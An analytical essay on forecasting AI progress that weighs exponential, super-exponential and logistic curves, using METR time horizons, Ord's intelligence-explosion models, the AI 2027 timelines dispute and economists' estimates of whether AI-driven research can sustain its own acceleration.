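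If a single process produces a smooth exponential, a forecaster can ask when that process will run out. An exponential produced by a series of processes lasts as long as researchers keep finding replacements in time, and the past curve contains no information about whether the next replacement exists. *METR Time Horizons* gives one reason to expect a gap between one process and the next. Developers could very quickly increase the computing power used for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, while it was a small share of their total. Once it is a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. The post therefore forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

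### Tests for acceleration

Epoch AI found a steeper line for reasoning models, which showed that progress has sped up since 2024 on most of the measures it examined. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and scored them on how well they predicted the next six months. It then repeated the test, adding one observation each time. Predicting unseen data is a much stronger test than the one Ge and colleagues used, because fitting past points closely does not by itself improve a curve's score.

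Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of straight lines, so Epoch could not say which kind of growth was correct. None of the eight curves it tested was an S-curve. Six were either a single straight line or curves that could only speed up. The other two could show a change to slower growth, but not a gradual approach to a ceiling. The test is good evidence that progress accelerated after reasoning models arrived, but it gives little evidence about how long the faster pace will last, because the steep middle of the reasoning S-curve would look the same as lasting faster growth.

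The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers have not concentrated their training on this kind of work, which might explain the result. However, Epoch had only a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

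The strongest claim of recent acceleration is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's index and has a range of 1.3 to three times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research.

Much of this result depends on models the public has never used. Data from public models alone could also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change of pace. METR's internal data points rule out a jump alone, but *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast also fits well. The difference matters for forecasts because faster growth would continue after a one-time jump. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*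 had earlier suggested that Mythos might reflect an unusually large and unsustainable increase in computing power for training. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

### Progress on work that nobody can mark automatically

Ordinary research is messier than the tasks in METR's suite, and AI does worse on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real internal research tasks. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

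Applying a logistic curve like METR's to these figures gives a very rough time horizon of 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These are far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview, but the estimated horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart. At 80% reliability, the same calculation gives a rise from 13 minutes to only 16, but this estimate is fragile because it lies far outside the range of the data.

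*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. It concludes that the famous charts badly mislead people about both the present level of AI and its future growth. The claim about the present level is well supported, but the claim about growth is weaker, because it depends on the chosen success rate and because researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve. Tests avoid the second problem by using a fixed set of tasks.

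METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show that AI is weaker at such work than at programming, but one round of testing cannot show whether AI is improving at it exponentially, steadily or hardly at all.

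### How near the bend could still be

The record rules out a ceiling of three or four hours for METR's time horizon, and Epoch's results make it unlikely that AI has improved at one constant pace since 2023. The record provides much less evidence about whether there is a ceiling just above the present level.

If METR's time horizon follows a logistic curve, then at the inflection point it is exactly half of what the early exponential trend predicts. That factor of two is smaller than the uncertainty in a single recent measurement, as the range for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12. The series could therefore have passed its inflection point in March 2026 without this being detectable from any one model's result.

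Such a bend would soon be visible. With a doubling time of four months, a logistic curve goes from 50% to 80% of its ceiling in eight months. If the inflection point was in March 2026, the horizon would have grown only 1.6-fold by November instead of fourfold, and would be a fifth of its value on the original exponential. If METR's longer tasks are reliable and its finding of continued exponential growth holds, an inflection point in March or earlier is unlikely for the tasks that showed this growth. An inflection point in the autumn would still fit all of these results.

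## Why self-improvement may start faster than exponential

Early on a logistic curve, the speed of growth is proportional to the current level, as in a new epidemic. But the ability of AI systems might grow faster than exponentially at first, if doubling it more than doubled the speed at which they improved their successors. Growth could still level off later.

### The growth exponent

Economists often allow for this by raising the level to a power, and Toby Ord starts from the same equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

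dA/dt = kA^p

A is a measure of AI capability, k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. Dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate of kA^(p−1). If p is 1, this is simply k, and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with capability, and if p is below 1, it falls. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p−1), so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before:

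| Exponent p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200% | Straight line |
| 0.5 | 141% | Quadratic |
| 0.8 | 115% | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 100% | Exponential |
| 1.2 | 87% | Infinite after 7.7 times the first doubling time |
| 2 | 50% | Infinite after twice the first doubling time |

Suppose p is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The next three take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. Someone could easily mistake the first three doublings for exponential growth with a doubling time of 10.5 months, because the true curve never falls more than about 10% below that exponential. METR's estimates of individual time horizons are much less precise than that.

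But each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so the doubling times add up to a finite total, just as Newman's series of 60-cent returns did:

1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + 0.66 + … = 1/(1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7

Capability therefore passes every finite level within 7.7 years. The first five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take half of that time. Capability reaches a thousand times its starting level after 5.8 years and a million times after 7.2.

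Mathematicians call a point where a quantity becomes infinite a singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects one in reality. People who use equations with a singularity normally think the equations describe part of the growth well but stop being accurate somewhere before that point.

Human population growth began this way. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and has since fallen by more than half. If population levels off, it will have followed an S-curve that grew faster than exponentially in its early part.

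### When AI supplies the research labour

The exponent for AI depends on how research turns effort into progress. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology that recent models of AI self-improvement have adopted:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The other two symbols stand for two ways in which research gets less productive:

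- **λ measures the gain from adding researchers who work in parallel.** It is at most 1. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At 0.6, they make it only 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work and need more coordination.
- **β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.** At 0.4, a tenfold improvement in technology cuts the percentage growth rate that a fixed staff can achieve by 60%.

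If the number of human researchers is fixed, L is constant and the exponent of A is 1 − β. This is below 1, so progress is slower than exponential. In Jones's account, technology still grew exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, also grew exponentially.

Now suppose that AI does the research. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour it provides for a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power that developers give it. The supply of labour is then L = CA, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

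dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the earlier growth equation with

p = 1 + λ − β

Replacing human researchers with AI adds λ to the exponent, because every improvement in the software also increases the amount of research labour. Ord notes that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec did something similar decades earlier, in equations where AI labour speeds up the development of computer chips.

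The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, or equivalently whenever λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns ratio r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To see why r equals λ/β, suppose research effort L grows at a steady rate g. In Jones's equation, efficiency A grows at the rate δL^λ A^(−β), which stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow at the same rate. This happens when A grows at the rate λg/β, so each doubling of effort brings λ/β doublings of efficiency.

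Ord uses r for the exponent, whereas here r is the ratio and p is the exponent. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 but the exponent is 1.2, because p = 1 + β(r − 1). The exponent is above 1 whenever the ratio is, so either one shows whether the loop accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on β. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the ratio is still 1.5, but the exponent is only 1.1. Each doubling then takes 93% as long as the last, and the whole series takes about 15 times as long as the first doubling, instead of 7.7 times.

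The derivation weakens the sceptics' argument that every past field of research has met diminishing returns. Returns diminish here too, since β is above zero. With β at 0.4, the exponent is 0.6 for a fixed staff of human researchers and 1.2 for AI researchers with λ at 0.6. Growth can still be faster than exponential if returns diminish slowly enough, and whether they do depends on the measured value of r.

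The derivation assumes that AI supplies all the labour, which is not yet true anywhere. It treats computing power only as a way to run AI researchers, but Newman and Lambert both stress that researchers also need it for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, adding AI researchers helps less than the equation implies. However, A measures efficiency, not intelligence, so the equation describes an explosion only in the amount of AI labour. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

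### Generation time

These equations treat feedback as instantaneous. In practice, a better model, chip or tool can't help with the next one until it is finished. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time each feedback loop takes the "generation time", a term from the study of populations and epidemics. An AI system can improve the software tools around a model in seconds. Designing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology can take decades.

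A simple case shows how much the delay matters. Suppose the exponent is 2, k is 1 and A starts at 1. If feedback is instantaneous, A becomes infinite at time 1. If instead the loop has a generation time of 1 and each turn adds A² all at once, A has only reached 2 at time 1. The following turns take it to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is still much faster than any exponential, but A never becomes infinite.

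The same is true of every loop with a fixed generation time. Only a finite number of turns fit in before any given date, and each of them adds a finite amount. Shortening the turns does not change this if they can never get shorter than some minimum. Ord's theorem states exactly what a singularity requires:

1. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many turns fit into a finite time. Turns that last 1, ½, ¼ and so on meet this condition because they add up to 2. Turns that last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do not, because their total grows without limit.
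2. The gains must add up to infinity. They may shrink from turn to turn, as long as they do not shrink too fast.

Both conditions are necessary, however well a loop meets one of them. Ord concludes that a singularity depends mainly on how fast the loop gets shorter and hardly at all on how much each turn achieves. He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, so he expects a strong feedback loop to normally produce faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity.

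The theorem classifies loops by what happens at infinity, which can be a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Ord contrasts two extreme cases. In one, the nth turn lasts 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. This loop has no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it grows to a 620-digit number in the first four turns, which take about two units of time. In the other, the nth turn lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n. This loop does have a singularity, yet it needs more than 60 units of time to raise A by 100. So ruling out a singularity doesn't show that A will be slow to reach the levels that matter to people.

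In 1985, Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals, a pattern related to Moore's law. If AI takes over the work of continuing this trend and the next doubling takes two years, the AI researchers will then run twice as fast. They will need only one year for the following doubling, six months for the one after that, and so on. These times add up to four years, so speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year.

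*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions three obstacles to this acceleration. Moore's law has needed ever more labour and capital, physics limits how fast computers can be, and factories need time to produce a new generation of chips. The factory delay would have an effect very soon. The fourth doubling in Solomonoff's series takes three months and the eleventh takes 17 hours. If nobody could design and manufacture new chips in under three months, the series would stop accelerating after four doublings. Speed would then double every three months, which is exponential growth again, but eight times as fast as the original exponential.

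### From human speed to a plateau

The same reasoning leads Ord to expect four phases, if each turn of the loop improves AI by about the same proportion:

1. **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and capability doubles at a steady pace.
2. **Acceleration.** AI does more and more of the work, which shortens the generation time. Growth is faster than exponential.
3. **Machine-speed exponential.** The generation time reaches its minimum, and capability doubles at a new, much faster pace.
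4. **Plateau.** Capability nears a ceiling, and the curve bends like a logistic one.

Suppose that each turn raises capability by 20%, that the first turn takes six months, and that each later turn takes 10% less time than the one before. After 17 turns, which take 50 months, capability has risen 22-fold. It would have risen less than fivefold in that time if every turn had taken six months. If turns could keep getting shorter without limit, the singularity, where capability becomes infinite, would come in month 60. If turns cannot get shorter than one month, they reach this minimum just after month 50, and capability then doubles every 3.8 months, reaching about 137 times its starting level by month 60.

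The minimum generation time makes no difference for the first 50 months, so a danger level at 20 times the present level would arrive on the same date with or without it. The gap between infinity and 137 appears only after those 50 months.

Ord's phases are tidy because the acceleration ends well before the ceiling has any effect. The two could also overlap. Adding the logistic damping factor to the equation for accelerating growth gives

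dA/dt = kA^p(1 − A/L)

where L is now the ceiling. The percentage growth rate is kA^(p−1)(1 − A/L). The first part of this rises with capability while the second part falls, and the product is highest when A is (p − 1)/p of the ceiling. With an exponent of 1.2, that is at 17% of the ceiling. The inflection point is at 55%.

As capability rises from 5% to 35% of its ceiling, the growth rate stays within about 10% of its peak, so this sevenfold rise would look almost perfectly exponential. On a logistic curve, the growth rate would fall by nearly a third over the same range. At 35%, capability would need to rise only another 1.6-fold to reach the inflection point.

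On a logistic curve, growth falls short of exponential as capability approaches its ceiling. A self-improvement loop can hide that shortfall, so capability could be well above 20% of its ceiling without any visible sign that the ceiling is near.

### What growth over a few years can show

Suppose that measurements showed four doublings, each clearly shorter than the last. They could continue in very different ways:

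| How the doubling times continue | First four doublings, in months | Time to 20 doublings | Time to 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is 13% shorter than the last | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 7.2 years | 7.7 years |
| They shrink in proportion to 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and so on | 12, 10.5, 9.3, 8.4 | 9.8 years | 20 years |
| They shrink until they reach 8 months | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 8.0 | 14 years | 67 years |

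The first series leads to a singularity. The second accelerates forever but never becomes infinite, and the third turns into an ordinary exponential. Over the first four doublings they differ by at most half a month, far too little to detect in data on AI.

The second series resembles the growth that results if dA/dt is proportional to A log A instead of a power of A. In Ord's example, A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers learn a little from one another, so their combined output is proportional to A log A. According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

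Ord concludes that growth measured over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one assumes a particular equation. A singularity depends on the whole curve, including the part that has not happened yet, and later growth can make up for a weak stretch. He still treats a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. Small errors matter most when the exponent is close to 1. A measured exponent of 1.05 ± 0.1, for example, is consistent with doubling times that steadily lengthen or steadily shorten.

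Even growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months would not imply a singularity. If that pattern continued, capability after t months would be about e^(0.05t²) times its starting level. That multiple is finite at every date, but it would exceed a trillion after two years. Whether the curve is technically singular therefore matters little to someone worried about harm, though it does matter to anyone using the equation to predict a date.

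Ord suggests measuring how long each turn of the loop takes. Regulators could require leading AI companies to report these generation times, especially for the two main stages of training a model. The reports would show whether the turns are getting shorter, and people could estimate how much shorter they can get by asking what takes up the time in each one. This information is more useful than another point on a capability chart, for the same reason that knowing when mosquitoes become scarce helped to forecast the Zika epidemic. Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he stressed the word "probably".

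### The dispute over AI 2027's curves

The best-known super-exponential forecast accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*. In April 2025, its forecasters published a model of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80% reliability until it was long enough for such work. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which corresponds to a growth exponent of about 1.15.

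In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique. One objection was that the curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the time horizon is today. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, the total is

T/(1 − d)

With T at 4.5 months and d at 0.9, this comes to 45 months. The formula does not include the present time horizon, so an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach an infinite time horizon in the same 45 months as one that could manage 15-minute tasks.

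*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the first doubling time. The forecasters think doublings get easier because of what AI can do at a given horizon, so an AI with a far shorter horizon would also be on a much slower part of the curve. This answer works mathematically. Going back from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds takes about 36 halvings, and at that point on the same curve, the doubling time would be around 16 years and the horizon would take about 160 years to become infinite. But the answer also shows how much the forecast depends on d, for which there is little direct evidence. If d were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the total would double to 90 months, and if it were 1, there would be no singularity.

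The forecasters have two reasons for expecting d to be below 1. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such a system with finite computing power and research, the time horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point. METR's researchers made the same argument when they introduced the measure.

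This is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it does not show when the acceleration starts. An 80% time horizon can also become infinite without a large change in ability. If a model's success rate on very long tasks levels off at 79%, its horizon is finite, but a successor that levels off at 81% has an infinite one. Ord's theorem does not apply to such a jump, because it assumes that each turn of the loop adds a finite amount. He also doubts that time horizons are a good guide to an explosion, since they measure the length of tasks rather than how fast AI can complete each turn of the loop.

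The forecasters' other reason is that longer tasks require different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and error correction. Those skills help with nearly every long task, so progress there should be more sudden. Lifland tried to put numbers on this before working out what they would imply for the curve. His estimates for going from one hour to four hours and from one week to four weeks implied a d of about 0.93. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied about 0.7. He does not regard these intuitions as strong evidence, though he thinks there is little else to rely on. The later version of the model uses a middle estimate of 0.92.

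Neither argument involves AI doing AI research. The model adds that effect separately, so even its "exponential" curves speed up over time. A time horizon that grows super-exponentially would therefore not show that the self-improvement loop had started to accelerate. The forecasters expect the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise linearly as effective computing power grows exponentially, and to accelerate over time only if AI speeds up research.

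Titotal also objected that the model matched the past badly and that many other curves would fit METR's data just as well. The forecasters agreed with the second point and blamed the poor match mainly on a programming error in the part of the model that handled AI's help with research. Fixing that error alone delayed the middle estimate for a superhuman coder by nine months. That fix and other corrections moved Lifland's estimate from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

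A forecast that moves by more than two years after corrections to the same model should not carry much weight on its own. Titotal thinks people should not base major decisions on models that lack strong theoretical or empirical support. The forecasters reply that decisions such as whether to go to law school depend on some view of when advanced AI will arrive, and that an imperfect model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. Both positions are reasonable, but the forecasters' argument is a better case for using many models with different curves than for relying on this one.

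The data cannot yet show whether growth is exponential or super-exponential. Leaving aside AI's help with research, suppose that the 80% time horizon was 15 minutes in April 2025 and took 4.5 months to double for the first time. By November 2026, the exponential gives 4.7 hours and the super-exponential curve gives 9.2. That factor of two is well within the uncertainty of METR's individual measurements. By April 2028, the exponential gives 64 hours and the super-exponential curve gives nearly 10,000, or about five years of full-time work. The two would then be easy to tell apart, provided METR has tasks long enough to distinguish 64 hours from anything longer.

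## How strong the self-improvement loop is today

Researchers cannot yet tell from charts of AI capability whether growth is exponential or super-exponential, so they have also begun to measure the self-improvement loop directly. Leading AI companies now publish figures on how they use AI in their own research. People often quote these figures together, but they cover three different things: how much of the research AI does, how much it speeds up the research, and whether that speed-up compounds. A company could hand nine-tenths of its programming to AI and hardly speed up if its researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish. It could also double its pace once and then stay there, because a model built in half the time is not necessarily any better at building the next one.

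### How much of the research AI does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before the company released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to cover the parts of research beyond coding, with a scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human does. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at or above AL3, where AI does large pieces of work under close direction. None was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that level would require an AI system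 to find a problem and devise, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but running time is only weak evidence of what the agents achieved. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

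Both companies are evaluating themselves, and the shares they report must level off by 100%, just as test scores do. A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is fast, but it measures how far automation has gone inside one company, not how close AI is to the limits of its ability.

Outside researchers ran a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Newman, 2026). They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

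The agent did all the engineering without help, but its two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It proposed sensible directions, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, it added caveats and carried on. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

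Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Blind peer review would avoid those biases, but its decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

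Anthropic's own data suggest the same weakness in judgement. The company found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a wrong choice, and asked its models what they would have done. A separate Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

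### How much faster research goes

Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures lines of code, not their quality. In March it asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much.

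Anthropic thinks, with good reason, that the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to two times. In a 2025 METR trial, AI made experienced programmers less productive.

Even if people's output did rise fourfold, research would speed up by less than that, because it also needs computing power for experiments, and AI does not make the chips run four times faster. By one estimate, researchers' salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. Economists often treat an input's share of the cost as a guide to how much it contributes. On that assumption, quadrupling the labour would multiply total research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

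New bottlenecks also appear. Anthropic says its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, an instance of the Amdahl's law effect that Lambert expected. At OpenAI, experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the record can't be attributed to AI alone.

The broadest evidence on speed is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has become roughly twice as fast. The estimate is based on the models the research produced, so it already includes the effect of the bottlenecks. But a year of faster progress does not show that each improvement will lead to a bigger one.

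### Whether the speed-up compounds

The most direct attempt to answer this comes from nine economists, two of them at METR. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three numbers to be greater than 1:

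- **The return to research.** This is the returns ratio r, the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the percentage by which better AI raises research effort.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability.** Better algorithms are useful to the loop only if they make models more capable.

The product can be called the strength of the loop. It resembles the 60 cents that came back from each dollar in Newman's example. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it as follows, with the Epoch Capabilities Index as the measure of capability:

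1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so a developer needs a third as much computing power to reach the same level. The staff and chips used for research have also roughly tripled each year. If steady growth in one produces steady growth in the other, r is the ratio of the two growth rates, ln 3/ln 3, which is 1.
2. Across past models, multiplying the training compute by e (about 2.7) goes with a rise of 6.5 points on the index, so a doubling is worth about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth the same.
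3. For the product to reach 1, each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers at all. If researchers now produce four times as much, the gain per point is the sixteenth root of 4, or about 9%.

Nine per cent is below the 15% threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop can't yet sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger. The strength of the loop is about 0.56 when calculated exactly, using logarithms.

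The index has been rising by about 15 points a year. At that pace, the threshold of a 15% gain per point means that a self-sustaining loop would need AI to multiply the productivity of research as a whole by eight every year. The estimated gain of 9% per point implies a yearly factor of a little under four.

A loop of strength 0.56 still has a large effect, because its gains add up as Newman's 60-cent returns did. If the strength stays at s while staff and chips keep growing steadily, AI progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − s) times the pace it would have had without AI's help, which is 2.3 times when s is 0.56.

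METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, with a range of 1.3 to three times. If AI's help caused the whole increase and the pace has now settled, the loop's strength is roughly 0.5, with a range of 0.23 to 0.67. These values are all below 1, so the acceleration is about what a loop that can't sustain itself would produce. But the pace may not have settled. A loop that recently became self-sustaining could also have doubled the pace so far and be about to increase it further.

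With a loop strength below 1, progress would begin to slow as soon as staff and computing power stopped growing. If β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, is 0.4, as in the earlier example, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take about 13% longer than the last. An observer might mistake this slowdown for a sign that AI was nearing its ceiling, even if it were still at a tiny fraction of what is possible.

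### How easily the answer changes

The calculation relies on a survey result that Cunningham and colleagues themselves consider very likely too high. It also spreads the gain evenly over 16 points, although they think AI's recent improvements have helped research more than earlier ones did. Changing one assumption at a time, with r still at 1, gives very different results:

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per point | Strength of the loop |
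|---|---|---|
| Fourfold gain over 16 points, as in Cunningham and colleagues | 9% | 0.56 |
| Twofold gain over 16 points | 4% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold gain in labour only, with labour a third of research effort | 3% | 0.19 |
| Fourfold gain, all of it in the last eight points | 19% | 1.13 |

The last row is above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, so an average taken since early 2025 can be below it even if the latest models have passed it. However, that row also assumes that a fourfold gain in people's output means a fourfold gain in research. If labour is only a third of research effort, the strength falls to 0.38.

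The return to research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms have improved. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Ho and colleagues found the threefold gain used in the calculation, also for pretraining. For all stages of training together, Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold a year and Ho, in a later article, tenfold. If research effort triples each year, these figures imply the following:

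| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Gain per point needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| Threefold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| Tenfold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold figure, the loop would need a gain of only 9% per point to sustain itself, and it would already be doing so. But the tenfold figure fits badly with the rest of the calculation. At 6.5 points for each factor of e, a rise of 15 points a year corresponds to a tenfold yearly gain from algorithms and training compute combined. Training compute alone has grown four- or fivefold a year, which leaves a two- to 2.5-fold gain for algorithms and puts r between 0.6 and 0.8. This check is rough too, because companies have published little about the training compute of their models since 2024.

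Earlier research on r is inconclusive. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho surveyed methods for estimating it in 2024. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) interpret the survey's results to mean that r could be above 1, though the evidence is imperfect and differs between fields. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same survey and a 2025 report by Eth and Davidson for the narrower claim that a fixed number of human researchers would not have produced accelerating progress in software and AI. That claim leaves open whether AI researchers would do so.

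Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing much faster than before but algorithms are not improving any faster, r is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher.

In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the paper's calibration "very loose" and say the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. They list many reasons why an acceleration might not last but find none of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid one. The best single guess from these numbers is that the loop has half the necessary strength, but it could already be strong enough.

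### Whether computing power holds research back

The calculation treats research effort as a single quantity to which AI researchers and chips both contribute. Newman and Lambert both raised the compute-bottleneck objection, which is that more researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips for experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu write research effort F as a combination of research compute K and labour L:

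F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, for example because better-designed experiments need fewer chips. If σ is below 1, each needs the other.

Suppose compute and researchers have equal weight, compute stays fixed, and the number of AI researchers rises a hundredfold. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is 2, research effort rises 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, research effort almost doubles, and no number of additional researchers could more than double it.

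The condition for an explosion therefore depends on σ. When σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. When σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight on labour must be above 1, so if labour has a weight of a third, r must be above 3. When σ is below 1, no value of r is enough as long as ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas in AI get easier to find fast enough to allow an explosion in that case.

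One estimate of σ, which measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other, uses 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages in that period, and the companies used much more of it per employee, as expected if it can easily replace labour. The estimate is 2.58, so on this evidence limited compute would not prevent an explosion.

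Whitfill and Wu then redefined the input as the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, because testing whether an idea works on the largest models may require an experiment nearly as large as those models. Models have grown so quickly that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. With this definition, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

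Both estimates are based on the same spending, in which companies devoted a growing share of their budgets to computing. If computing was getting cheaper, the growing share suggests that they were substituting it for other inputs. If experiments were getting more expensive, it suggests that they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

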